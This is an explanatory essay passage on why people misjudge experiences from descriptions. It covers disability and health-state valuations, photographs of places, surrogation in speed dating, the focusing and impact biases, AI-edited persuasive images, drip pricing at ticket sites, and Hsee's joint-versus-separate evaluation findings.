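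Elizabeth Barnes argues against this use of the idea in *The Minority Body* (2016). She holds that physical disability is a "mere difference". A disability can rule out some good things and make others possible, and it may be bad for a particular person, but on her view it does not by itself make people worse off. How well a disabled person's life goes depends on what else is in it, including how other people treat her. Barnes relies heavily on the testimony of disabled people who value their lives as they are. She thinks others dismiss this testimony partly out of prejudice, which would wrong the speakers and lose evidence.

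She answers the comparison with the fox by pointing out that everyone adapts to what is possible for them. A man may be content never to be pregnant, and nobody concludes that he has persuaded himself to ignore a loss. A gay woman in a hostile town may be glad to be gay although her life would be easier otherwise. People dismiss a preference as adaptive only when they already believe that the person's situation is bad. So disabled people's adaptation isn't independent evidence that disability is bad.

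This argument shows that adaptation alone does not make a preference mistaken, but not that any particular preference is sound. Deciding that takes other evidence, such as the comparisons made by people who became disabled as adults. They have known both conditions, so their comparisons deserve more weight than those of someone who has known only one. They also disagree with one another, which is consistent with Barnes's view. Her conclusion should not be applied to everything on the EQ-5D, because she is writing about physical disability, and severe depression or pain may well be bad for nearly everyone who has it.

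Critics object that if disability were neutral, it should be acceptable to cause it. Barnes answers that it is wrong to interfere drastically with someone's life even when the result is no worse. For example, it would be wrong to turn a straight person gay against their will, but it would not follow that being gay is bad. She adds that becoming disabled is very hard on a person even if being disabled is not. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu reply that removing a disability from a child should then need as much justification as causing one, which few people accept. Whoever is right, the distinction between becoming disabled and being disabled is useful because healthy people tend to miss it when they read descriptions of health conditions.

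### Paul on experiences that cannot be valued in advance

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), questions whether people can form any estimate, biased or not, of how good some outcomes would be. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what a person cares about most. Her examples include an imaginary offer to become a vampire, having a first child and, for someone born deaf, gaining hearing through an implant.

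According to the argument, a person must put a value on each outcome to choose rationally by expected value. For many outcomes, that value depends on what living through them is like for her. If the experience is of a new kind, she can't know this beforehand, so she can't assign the value. Thinking more carefully would not help, because she can learn what the experience is like only by having it.

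One reply is that a woman considering a colostomy (an opening through which the bowel empties into a bag) can ask people who have had one. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats the unknown value of the outcome as one more uncertainty in the decision. Suppose that 80% of people with a colostomy value their lives at 0.9 and 20% at 0.4. She can then use the average, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, even if she has no idea what living with a colostomy is like. Paul objects that deciding this way sets aside her own perspective on something central to her life. The operation might also change her preferences, and the calculation doesn't settle whether her present or her future preferences should count. Paul suggests that people facing such choices instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

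Paul's objection has some force for the woman, but less for a health system, which has no perspective of its own to set aside and has to rely on averages anyway. For a health system, the objection is mainly a reason to doubt valuations by people who have never been in the state. It only partly supports using patients' valuations instead, because a weight compares a state with full health, and the dialysis patients misjudged the healthy side of that comparison even though most of them had presumably once been healthy.

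### Whose values count in policy

Defenders of public values often argue that using them is fair because the public pays for the health service, anyone may need it, and patients have an interest in the result. These arguments are about who should decide how to spend the money, and they don't show that the public knows what a health state is like. The usual interviews don't ask the public about spending either. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation in London, points out that participants consider their own health from a personal point of view. When researchers ask people what the health system should do for patients near the end of life, many would put better quality of life ahead of longer life.

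Britain's new value set is again based on the public's valuations of health states. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,200 time trade-off interviews with a representative sample of UK adults. The interviews took place in 2023 and each participant valued ten states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, the society that publishes the journal. The interviews covered 102 states, and a statistical model supplied the weights for the remaining 3,023. The worst state has a weight of −0.567, so ten healthy years followed by ten years in that state have the same value as about 4.3 healthy years alone.

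NICE adopted the new set on 27 August 2026 (Lamb 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). It replaced weights from interviews held in the 1990s. Anxiety, depression and usual activities now count for more, and OHE notes that mobility and self-care count for less, though pain is still the greatest concern. Some of the change may come from the new questionnaire and interview method rather than a change in people's views.

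The weights in the new set are also higher on average and span a narrower range. This has the effect worked out earlier for the two drugs. In a sample of 39 past decisions that NICE reported, the cost per QALY of cancer medicines fell by a median of 12%. For medicines that improve quality of life in other conditions but don't prolong life, such as treatments for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis, it rose by a median of 59%. NICE acknowledges that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out.

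NICE describes the new weights as a more accurate picture of what matters to people today. Independent checks of the interviews and the model support this claim about the public's preferences, but nobody checked whether the participants were right about life in the health states they read about. In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) caution that value sets can differ without one being more accurate than another, since there may be no external standard to judge them against.

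In Sweden, by contrast, the Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) long stated a preference in its guidelines for weights from people in a health state over weights from people who imagine it. TLV has since revised its general guidelines with effect from 1 October 2026, according to Quantify Research's *TLV update* (2026). To obtain experience-based weights, Swedish researchers asked people in general population surveys to value their own current health. *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L Health States* (Burström, Teni and colleagues, 2020) does this for the newer EQ-5D-5L questionnaire. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* (Sun, Chuang and colleagues, 2022) provides a set of the usual kind, based on 785 interviews about described states.

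The choice of weights makes the most difference for the worst states. *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system* reports that the Swedish experience-based weights for the older questionnaire run from 0.34 for the worst state to 0.97 for the best. These weights come from a study with more than 45,000 participants. The old UK weight for the worst state was −0.594. Ten more years of life in that state therefore count as a gain of 3.4 QALYs by the Swedish weights and a loss of 5.9 by the British ones. Restoring someone from the worst state to the best gains 0.63 QALYs a year by the Swedish weights and 1.59 by the British ones.

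Part of this difference comes from differences between the countries and methods, so it does not measure how wrong the British public was. The Swedish weight for the worst state is also less certain than the size of the survey suggests, because few people that ill answer surveys. In the 2014 English survey that Cheng and colleagues analysed, only 1.5% of respondents were in a state that the old UK weights put below zero, and the survey left out everyone in care homes and other institutions. So even when values are meant to come from people's own experience, those in the worst health are the least likely to be counted.

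## Places and people judged from photographs and profiles

A photograph seems to leave out much less than a few lines about an illness, which omit most of a patient's life. People often book a hotel, view a flat or agree to a date after seeing little more than photographs. Judgments from photographs are also easier to check, because a researcher can take someone to the place in the picture and ask for a second judgment there.

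### Landscapes in pictures and on foot

Environmental psychologists, who study how people respond to their surroundings, have for decades often used photographs in place of real landscapes and streets. By 1990 most researchers considered photographs good enough for this purpose. That year Stamps pooled eleven studies that compared ratings of photographs with ratings made on site, and found a combined correlation of 0.86.

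Heft, in *What's Wrong with Using Photographs of the Environment in Environmental Perception Research?*, thinks researchers too quickly accepted photographs as substitutes for real places. Many of the studies in the early reviews compared one kind of picture with another, such as colour with black and white, and never took anyone to the place. The studies that did include site visits usually asked one group to rate the photographs and a different group to rate the sites, so they could compare only the groups' averages.

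Hull and Stewart (1992) avoided this problem by following the same people. They asked 90 hikers in a national forest to rate the scenery at points along their route. Three months later, and again after nine months, the hikers rated colour photographs of the same sites. The correlation between the two sets of ratings, calculated separately for each hiker, averaged 0.60. Only 20% of the hikers had a correlation above 0.80, and for 34 of the 90 it was not statistically significant. With only 12 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so those 34 hikers' two sets of ratings could still have been related. Eleven of the 12 sites received higher ratings for beauty in photographs than on foot.

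The photographs may not explain all of the disagreement. Months had passed between the ratings, and people rarely give exactly the same answers twice, even about the same picture. To measure how much the photographs contributed, a study would also need hikers to rate the sites on foot a second time.

### Why averages can agree when individuals don't

Suppose each rating is the sum of two parts. One is the site's general appeal, which varies between sites with variance T. The other is a personal part with variance P, which includes the hiker's mood, the weather that day and whatever the photograph happens to leave out. If the personal parts are unrelated to one another, the expected correlation between one hiker's ratings on site and from photographs is

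T / (T + P)

and the correlation between the averages of n hikers is

T / (T + P/n)

With T = 0.6 and P = 0.4, the correlation is 0.60 for one hiker, as in the forest, 0.94 for the averages of ten hikers, and 0.99 for the averages of 90. The same photographs could therefore look mediocre or almost perfect, depending on whether the researcher averages the ratings before correlating them.

A park authority choosing a viewpoint site for thousands of visitors can reasonably use the averages, but someone choosing a cabin for her own holiday needs the figure for one person. The table shows how well she could do by making the best possible use of the pictures, assuming that her ratings of different places would follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale.

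| Correlation between picture and place | Typical error | Chance that the better-looking of two places is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points | 50% |
| 0.60 | 1.2 points | 70% |
| 0.86 | 0.8 points | 83% |

At a correlation of 0.60, she would choose the worse of two cabins three times in ten. Even a correlation of 0.86 allows large errors about particular places, such as a cabin with a fine view and a motorway behind it.

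A correlation also doesn't reveal a bias that affects every picture equally. If people rated every photograph two points higher than the place itself, the correlation would still be 1. This bias wouldn't affect someone's choice between two cabins she had seen only in pictures, but it would affect her choice between a cabin and staying at home, because she would overrate only the cabin.

### Video and virtual reality

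In 2010 Stamps pooled comparisons of still displays of 32 sites with moving ones, such as videos and virtual reality, and found a correlation of 0.82 between people's responses to the two. This suggests that people respond to both in similar ways, but it is little evidence of how they would respond to the places themselves.

In Heft's own experiments, the difference between stills and video depended on the question. In 2000, Heft and Nasar showed people part of a path either as a six-second video clip or as a single frame from the clip, shown for six seconds. People liked looking at the still more. In 2005, Heft and Poe repeated the comparison with landscapes and also asked people how much they would like to spend time there. People again liked looking at the stills more, but their answers about spending time there did not differ. People can like looking at one image of a place more than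 another without being more eager to visit, so a survey that asks only whether they like the image may mislead a planner.

People also look at a photograph of a place differently from the place itself. In a 2018 study by Sun and colleagues, people spent a minute looking at a Japanese garden directly, through a window, or on a slide taken from the same position. With the slide, their eyes stopped at more points and rested on each for longer. The researchers measured attention, so this does not show whether the slide changed anyone's opinion of the garden.

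*A Review of Street Representation Methods for Pedestrian Surveys*, by Merlin and Asumang, covers a wider range of methods for representing streets, from on-site interviews and immersive virtual reality to photographs and drawings. Virtual reality lets people look around, but a designer still has to decide whether to include traffic noise.

Selection is a problem for every medium. Researchers nearly always choose which photographs to use. In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that researchers should sample places at random, as they sample people. The woman in Wentworth's thought experiment saw random pictures of each world, but a landlord can take a hundred pictures of a flat and publish the best five.

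### A speed date predicted from a profile

People can misjudge each other from photographs too. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) describes an experiment in which female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. Some saw his photograph and a short profile, which according to Time (2009) listed his name, age, height, hometown and favourite film, sport, book, song, food and college class. The others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her date with him.

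After making her prediction, each woman also received the other kind of information, so all the women had the same information before their dates. Afterwards, each rated how much she had enjoyed the date. The average error was 49% smaller for predictions based on a stranger's rating than for those based on the photograph and profile. Gilbert reports 25 participants, while press accounts mention 33 women and eight men. The other eight women presumably supplied the ratings, one for each man.

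National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that 75% of the women thought they could have predicted this date more accurately from the profile than from the rating, and 84% thought the same about a future date with a different man.

A second experiment gave a similar result with bad news. Gilbert and his colleagues told 88 students that someone would read a story they had written and classify their personality as type A, B or C. Half of the students read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The other half learned only how one other student had felt after being classified as type C, the unflattering one. All the students were then classified as type C. Those who knew only the other student's reaction had predicted their own feelings with 63% less error than those who had read the descriptions. When the researchers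 described the experiment to a separate group, most people expected the descriptions to be more useful.

The rating may have helped because the other woman had found out whether the man was easy to talk to, which his profile did not show. It may also have corrected the women's pessimism about speed dates in general. According to National Geographic, the women enjoyed their dates more than they had predicted, so a high rating from anyone could have improved their predictions, even if it concerned another man. The researchers could have tested this by showing some women a rating of a different date. The rating may also have influenced the outcome. All the women saw it before the date, and someone who has just read that another woman gave a man 80 may enjoy his company more, or report that she did. That would make the rating look like a better predictor than it was.

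Walsh and Ayton (2009) use the term "surrogation" for relying on the feelings of people who are having an experience instead of imagining it oneself, for example by asking patients about their illness. Later work by Gilbert's group, summarised in a grant report to the National Science Foundation, found that Koreans underuse such information too, and that strangers' ratings were as useful as friends', although people expected friends' ratings to be better.

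Surrogation works only as far as people react alike. Gilbert told Harvard Magazine (*Pleasure by Proxy*, 2010) that two random people would rank all human experiences in almost the same order, and that the method does badly in the rare cases where reactions vary widely, such as favourite numbers. He may be right about experiences as different as a good meal and a broken leg, but people seldom have to choose between those. Two pleasant flats, or two pleasant men, differ much less in general appeal, so which is better for someone depends more on her own taste.

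### Houses, sunshine and the focusing illusion

People can also know a place well and still misjudge how happy they would be living there. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Location, Location, Location*, studied students whose university assigned them to houses by lottery for the rest of their time there. The students predicted how happy they would be in each house, and the researchers compared these predictions with residents' later happiness. Students expected the house to make a large difference, but those in desirable houses were less happy than predicted, those in undesirable houses were happier, and the two groups ended up about equally happy. The lottery makes it unlikely that the groups were similar because cheerful students had chosen the worse houses.

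The students had given too much weight to location and other physical features, which varied a lot between houses, and too little to the people they would live with and the sense of community. These social features mattered more to their happiness but varied less between houses, so they did not stand out in a comparison.

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, found a similar error about whole regions. They asked students in southern California and the Midwest to rate either their own satisfaction with life or that of a student like themselves in one of the two regions. Students in the two regions were about equally satisfied, but both groups expected the Californian to be more satisfied than the Midwesterner, mainly because of the climate and cultural opportunities.

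Schkade and Kahneman attributed this error to the focusing illusion, which could also affect how healthy people judge an illness. The size of the error depends on how often people notice a feature once they live with it. Suppose sunshine lifts a woman's mood by 2 points when she notices it, and she notices it during 5% of her waking hours. It then raises her average mood by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points. When she imagines moving to California, she is thinking about the sunshine the whole time, so she may expect a lift of nearly 2 points. This calculation covers only effects that depend on attention. A noisy road that disturbs her sleep can make her irritable all day without her thinking about it, and she may underestimate its effect.

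Experiments with football fans provide some direct evidence for this explanation. Wilson and colleagues found in 2000 that fans overestimated how much a win or loss would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Fans who first considered how they would spend the following days made more moderate predictions. A similar exercise made no difference for disability, as described earlier, so the focusing illusion does not explain every error of this kind.

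Affective forecasts are predictions of one's own feelings. The impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or for how long an event will affect those feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give examples including the end of a relationship, an unwanted pregnancy test result and university teachers being denied tenure. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) warns that people make such mistakes about others' feelings too. It argues that donors therefore tend to underrate problems that are hard to imagine and to which people do not adapt.

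### Did people misunderstand the question?

In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued that a flaw in the usual method exaggerates the bias. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general". After the event, the researchers ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. If people take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think of the event, their predictions and later reports are about different feelings.

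To test this, the researchers asked 394 students before the 2008 American presidential election how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Half predicted how they would feel in general, and half predicted how they would feel about his victory. The wording made almost no difference to the predictions. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 and 7.50 on a nine-point scale, and John McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. After the election, students who rated their happiness in general showed the usual bias, and their ratings correlated only 0.30 with their predictions. Those who rated their happiness about the result had predicted it far more accurately, with a correlation of 0.89. McCain's supporters felt as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted.

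In a second study, at least three-quarters of the students asked the general question said they had taken it to be about the election result. The focusing illusion might itself have caused this misunderstanding, so the researchers tried to clear it up without reminding people of the rest of their lives. They asked students how happy they would be in general after a disappointing exam grade. Some students first predicted how they would feel about the grade itself and said whether it would affect their overall mood.

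| Students who got a lower grade than expected | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| General question alone | 4.42 | 6.36 |
| General question after the two extra questions | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| Question about the grade itself | 4.34 | 4.04 |

The two extra questions reduced the error from 1.94 points to 0.63. Few students got at least the grade they expected, so the result mainly concerns disappointing grades.

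Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies, and this part of their paper drew the strongest criticism. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, classified studies badly, miscoded some of them, and combined conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine, Lench and Kaplan (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, responded that after they made the exclusions and changes their critics recommended, forecasts were still more accurate when people later reported their feelings about the event, or reported them immediately after it.

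The election and exam studies don't depend on how anyone codes the older literature, and they are good evidence that part of the measured bias comes from how people interpret the question. The same objection applies to the housing study if students took a question about their happiness in a house to mean their feelings about the house. But someone choosing where to live needs to know how she will feel on an ordinary day. She can correctly predict that she will be delighted whenever she thinks about her new kitchen and still pay too much for it, if she treats that delight as a measure of how much better her life will be.

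### Improved and edited photographs

Sellers have a reason to make people's estimates too high. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Can Lower-Quality Images Lead to Greater Demand on AirBnB?*, argue that excellent photographs bring a host more bookings at first, but can reduce later demand if guests arrive with expectations the host can't meet. They infer this from a statistical model of the market, which is weaker evidence than asking guests what they expected and what they found. If they are right, reviews give some hosts a reason to avoid the most flattering pictures, though someone selling a house only once has no such reason.

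Image-editing software has made flattering pictures much easier to make. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) used an AI image editor to improve pictures of hotels, houses, products and job candidates. They first asked the editor for a more appealing version of each picture, then refined the instructions over many rounds, using an AI model to compare the versions and suggest changes. The editor had to keep the subject of each picture recognisable.

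Sixty-four people then made 30 choices each between pairs of pictures. They chose original pictures about 30% of the time, pictures edited once 56–62% of the time, and pictures from the final round 62–68% of the time, depending on which of three search methods the researchers had used. Most of the effect came from the first edit. The AI model had selected the later edits by its own preferences, so the study did not test how far a search based on people's choices could go. With the researchers' own method, the effect was largest for job candidates, where people chose the originals 19% of the time and the final versions 72% of the time. For products, the figures were 38% and 60%.

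Some edits changed only the presentation, for instance by showing a house at dusk instead of in daylight or removing a parked car. Others added a patio, a pool or a fire pit, or put a job candidate in a suit. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that people have good reason to prefer a house with a pool, so their choices were not necessarily irrational. But a buyer who believes the picture is mistaken if the advertised house has no pool. The experiment shows that editing changes people's estimates, but it did not measure how disappointed anyone would be, because the participants never visited a house or stayed in a hotel.

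The researchers also tried having an AI model edit both pictures in each pair, to even out differences in features such as lighting and background, before another 40 people chose between them. After three rounds of editing, people chose the original house, hotel, product or candidate about 45% of the time on average, up from 26%. But this worked partly by giving the original pictures some of the improvements already made to the others, so a buyer might compare two houses on more equal terms and still overestimate both.

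## Purchases judged through labels, price displays and comparisons

Sellers can also make a purchase look better by revealing part of the price late. Someone looking for concert tickets may find a seat listed at $100 and learn of a compulsory $15 fee only when she is about to pay. This practice, called drip pricing, is convenient to study because the seat and its total price are the same no matter when the seller reveals the fee.

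### Fees revealed at the checkout

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by StubHub, a ticket resale website, on how customers respond when fees are shown later in a purchase. The site had included all its fees in the listed prices since January 2014. For about ten days in August 2015, it kept doing so for a randomly chosen half of its American visitors and showed the other half the fees, about 15% of the ticket price, only at the checkout. Several million people took part without knowing it.

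Visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21% more on average. They were 14.1% more likely to buy at least one ticket, and those who bought paid 5.7% more per seat, partly because they chose seats closer to the stage. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to people choosing more expensive tickets. The true share is probably higher, because showing fees late also leads more people to buy, and these additional buyers tend to choose cheap seats, which lowers the average price.

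People choose better seats because a percentage fee adds more dollars to an expensive ticket than to a cheap one. Hiding the fee therefore makes the better seat look closer in price. Suppose a woman is choosing between two seats:

| | Back seat | Front seat |
|---|---|---|
| What the seat is worth to her | $132 | $175 |
| Listed price | $100 | $140 |
| Price with a 15% fee | $115 | $161 |
| Her gain at the listed price | $32 | $35 |
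| Her gain at the full price | $17 | $14 |

She chooses the back seat if she sees full prices from the start, but the front seat if she sees listed prices. When the fee appears, the front seat is still worth $14 more than it costs, so she has good reason to buy it rather than give up on the concert. Switching to the back seat would gain her only another $3, and she would have to search again.

Many visitors noticed the fee and left. Those who saw it late were 19% more likely to click on a ticket, but only 18.5% of those who reached the checkout page bought one, compared with 33.4% of those who saw the fee earlier. Fewer than a quarter went back to look at other tickets. Experience helped only a little, since people who had visited the site at least ten times still spent 15% more when they saw the fee late. After the experiment, StubHub moved everyone to late fees. Customers who had already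 bought tickets with a late fee then spent about as much as those who had not, so people did not seem to learn to allow for the fee after paying it once.

Some buyers may have misjudged their purchases even though all of them saw the full price before paying. The two groups had the same information by the end and still made different choices. The choices of people who saw full prices throughout are a reasonable benchmark, because they could compare seats by what each would cost in total. The experiment did not measure regret. Buyers who had seen late fees were slightly less likely to stop using StubHub over the next year, which suggests that few felt badly cheated, though Blake and colleagues warn that they may have come back because the tickets arrived as promised.

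Revealing a fee late in a purchase does not always raise sales. Blake and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 34,000 online customers, in which a German cinema hid its surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More people began a purchase, but enough of them dropped out when they saw the full price that total demand did not change. Someone who has already chosen a film has fewer options to compare than someone choosing among hundreds of seats, which could explain part of the difference.

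### The rules on late fees and their results

StubHub had a commercial reason to go back to revealing its fees late in the purchase. According to the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, showing full prices had put the company at a disadvantage against competitors that did not. A seller that shows its fees upfront can look more expensive than a rival whose tickets cost the same, and a rule that makes all sellers do so removes this disadvantage.

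Since 12 May 2025, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total price, including all compulsory fees, wherever they show a price. The British ban, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, is broader. It has applied since 6 April 2025 and affects most businesses, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

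The FTC alleged that StubHub broke the American rule in its first days. On 14 May 2025 the site offered seats at an American football game for $236 each and revealed a $59 fee only at checkout, which raised the price by 25%. StubHub agreed to a settlement, and the FTC says the company must compensate people who bought tickets between 12 and 14 May.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the ban. In June 2026 it fined StubHub UK £889,200 and ordered it to refund 51,350 customers about £10 per transaction. The CMA had already fined the AA and BSM driving schools £4.2 million over a £3 booking fee (Music Business Worldwide, *StubHub fined $1.2M by UK market watchdog over hidden fees*). In November, the CMA (2026) provisionally found that another resale site, viagogo, may also have broken the law.

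These cases show that regulators are enforcing the rules, but they provide little evidence about whether buyers now choose better. Compliance was still incomplete in the first months. A CMA review of more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors found possible problems in 14 of those sectors, according to SCL's *CMA issues final price transparency guidance and launches first investigations* (2025).

In an internal document from June 2025, quoted by the FTC, StubHub attributed an early rise in sales to competitors' having switched to full prices when it had not. It predicted that it would lose sales after switching, because "Lowest lead-in price wins". This agrees with the 2015 experiment, but the evidence is limited to one company's interpretation of a few days' sales.

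Sellers may respond to fee-disclosure rules by changing their prices. In *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, Tran, Madio and colleagues (2024) studied Airbnb's earlier decision to display cleaning fees more openly in the European Union. Some hosts lowered their fees and others raised their nightly rates, according to UNLV, one researcher's university. Estimates of savings from newer rules are still forecasts. In *NYC hotel junk fee crackdown will save millions*, Mahoney expects New York City's hotel rule to save people between $46.4 million and $67.4 million a year.

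### Dinner sets judged together and apart

Even when buyers see the full price, how much they think the goods are worth to them can depend on what else they see. Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist, demonstrated this with two sets of dinnerware in *Less Is Better* (1998). The smaller set had eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 intact pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more usable pieces than the smaller set.

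Some participants saw both sets, which Hsee calls joint evaluation, and others saw only one, which he calls separate evaluation. They said how much they would pay:

| | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 9 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |
| Participants who saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |

Hsee explains the reversal by how easy each feature is to judge. Few people know whether 24 pieces is a lot for a dinner set, so the number has little effect on someone who sees only one set, but broken saucers are obviously bad. When people compare the sets side by side, they can tell that the larger one has more intact pieces.

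Judgments of single sets resemble those of pain described earlier, in which adding five minutes of milder discomfort made an episode seem less bad. In both cases people seem to judge by something like an average. All the pieces in the smaller set are usable, but only 31 of the 40 in the larger one are, so the extra pieces lower the average even though they add to the total.

A buyer could sensibly pay less for the larger set, since the broken saucers would have to be thrown away and might be a sign that the seller handled the whole set carelessly. But these reasons would not explain a similar result with ice cream. Hsee found that people who saw only one serving would pay more for seven ounces overflowing a small cup than for eight ounces in a larger cup that was not full. People who saw both preferred the larger serving.

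Later studies support the general finding. The economist John List reported in 2002 that collectors who saw only one bundle bid more for ten good baseball cards than for the same ten with three poorer cards added. These were real bids, so the effect is not limited to hypothetical purchases. *Many Labs 2* (2018), an international replication project, repeated another of Hsee's experiments with more than 7,000 people. Participants rated a friend who gave them an expensive $45 scarf as more generous than one who gave them a cheap $55 coat. The difference was 0.78 standard deviations, slightly larger than in Hsee's study. This replication tested only separate evaluation, so it doesn't show that a direct comparison reverses the judgment. Vonasch and colleagues (2023) repeated several of Hsee's experiments with both separate evaluation and direct comparison, and described the replication as mostly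 successful.

### When comparing makes the estimate worse

Comparing the dinner sets helps because the buyer notices cups she could use. Comparison can also make buyers notice differences that will hardly matter to them later. A customer who sees two televisions side by side in a shop may pay £400 more for the one with the slightly sharper picture. At home she will have only one, and she may never notice the difference.

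Hsee and Jiao Zhang (2004) named this error distinction bias. Comparing options directly tends to make people overestimate how much the difference between them will affect someone's experience. In one experiment, participants imagined that they had published a book of poems. Some predicted how happy they would be with sales of 0, 80, 160 and 240 copies, and expected each increase to make them happier. Others imagined only one of these results. Those who imagined no sales were unhappy, but those who imagined 80, 160 or 240 were about equally happy.

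Another experiment measured how people felt during real experiences. Some participants chose between recalling a failure in their lives while eating a large piece of chocolate and recalling a success while eating a small piece. Most chose the large piece. The researchers assigned other participants to one of the two tasks, and those who recalled a success with the small piece were happier. The people who chose had given too much weight to the amount of chocolate and too little to the kind of memory.

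Hsee and Zhang argue that comparison mainly exaggerates differences of degree, such as a larger or smaller piece of chocolate. People are better at predicting the effect of a difference in kind, such as recalling a success rather than a failure. The woman choosing a job in the opening example could exaggerate the effect of the salary difference if she had two offers, one for interesting work at $60,000 and one for dull work at $70,000. The extra $10,000 is easy to see while she compares the offers, but she will live on only one of the salaries and do the work every day.

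Comparing options is sometimes better than judging them one at a time. A car that protects its passengers better in a crash is more valuable even if its owner never thinks about the difference, and a buyer may discover the difference only by comparing cars. Separate evaluation is a better guide when a feature's value depends on noticing it, as with the television's picture. The way AI developers collect ratings for training matters for the same reason, because they often ask people to choose between two answers that a user would normally see one at a time.

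### Saving 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds

Numbers are especially hard to judge without a comparison when they describe something people don't ordinarily buy. Contingent valuation is a survey method in which people state what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as protecting wildlife. In a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people in Atlanta shopping malls read about migratory birds dying in ponds of waste oil and stated how much they would pay to cover the ponds with nets. Each person read that the nets would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

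The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If respondents were valuing the birds themselves, they valued each bird at 4 cents when there were 2,000 and at less than a twentieth of a cent when there were 200,000. People may reasonably value additional birds less once many are safe, but it is hard to see why this would make the next 198,000 worth only $8 when the first 2,000 were worth $80.

Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues later suggested that the number of birds hardly matters because people respond to an image, such as an exhausted bird soaked in oil. The image is much the same for any number of birds, so the amount people would pay reflects how upsetting the image is. Other researchers have suggested that people are paying for the satisfaction of helping a good cause, which also need not grow with the number of birds. Under either explanation, these amounts would be a poor guide for a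 government deciding how much to spend on nets.

Survey researchers, including Michael Hanemann and Richard Carson, dispute what the study shows. The questionnaire also told respondents what share of the bird population the nets would save: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". Respondents who considered these shares could reasonably regard all three programmes as small and similar. The researchers also objected to recruiting people in shopping malls and leaving them to fill in the questionnaire themselves, because careful surveys use trained interviewers and explain exactly what the money would buy. In 1997, Carson listed more than 30 other studies in which people did offer to pay more for a larger amount of a good.

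The oil company Exxon funded the bird study after its 1989 tanker spill in Alaska, when surveys of this kind could affect how much polluters had to pay. This financial interest is a reason to examine the design closely, but it does not make the answers false.

The defence shows that people are not always insensitive to quantity, and the percentages make the bird study a weak test by itself. But many of the studies that found sensitivity tested only whether people would pay more for a larger amount. Desvousges and other critics reply that the increase should also be of a plausible size. If people offered $80 for 2,000 birds and $100 for 200,000, a large enough survey would find a statistically significant difference, but the answers would still be a poor guide to how many ponds are worth covering.

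### Posters chosen for reasons

Timothy Wilson and colleagues tested whether people judge better when they stop to think about why they like something in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). Female students looked at five posters, two of paintings by Monet and van Gogh and three with humorous pictures. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about something unrelated. Each student then chose one poster to take home.

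About a third of the students who had given reasons chose a humorous poster, compared with about one in twenty of the others. When the researchers phoned the students a few weeks later, those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice on average.

Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. A student can easily explain why a captioned picture of an animal is funny, but she may struggle to describe what she likes about a Monet. She then takes the reasons she wrote down as evidence of what she prefers, so the funny poster seems better to her. By the time the effect wears off, she has already chosen the poster and taken it home. In terms of the earlier formula, both groups saw the same posters, and the writing task changed the students' beliefs about their own tastes.

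The experiment included only about 40 students, and nearly everyone in the comparison group preferred the paintings, so the result might not hold for choices on which people disagree. Giving reasons may also have made students more critical of whatever they chose. The researchers could have checked this by giving some students a randomly chosen poster after they wrote down their reasons.

An earlier experiment by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had a similar result. Students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who analysed their reasons. Agreement with experts is a less convincing benchmark than later satisfaction, because a student who disagrees with experts about jam may just have different tastes.

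These results apply best to choices that depend on feelings people find hard to describe. The ticket buyer's choice depends instead on facts that are easy to state and that she only needs to remember, so she would have done better to write down the full price of each seat.

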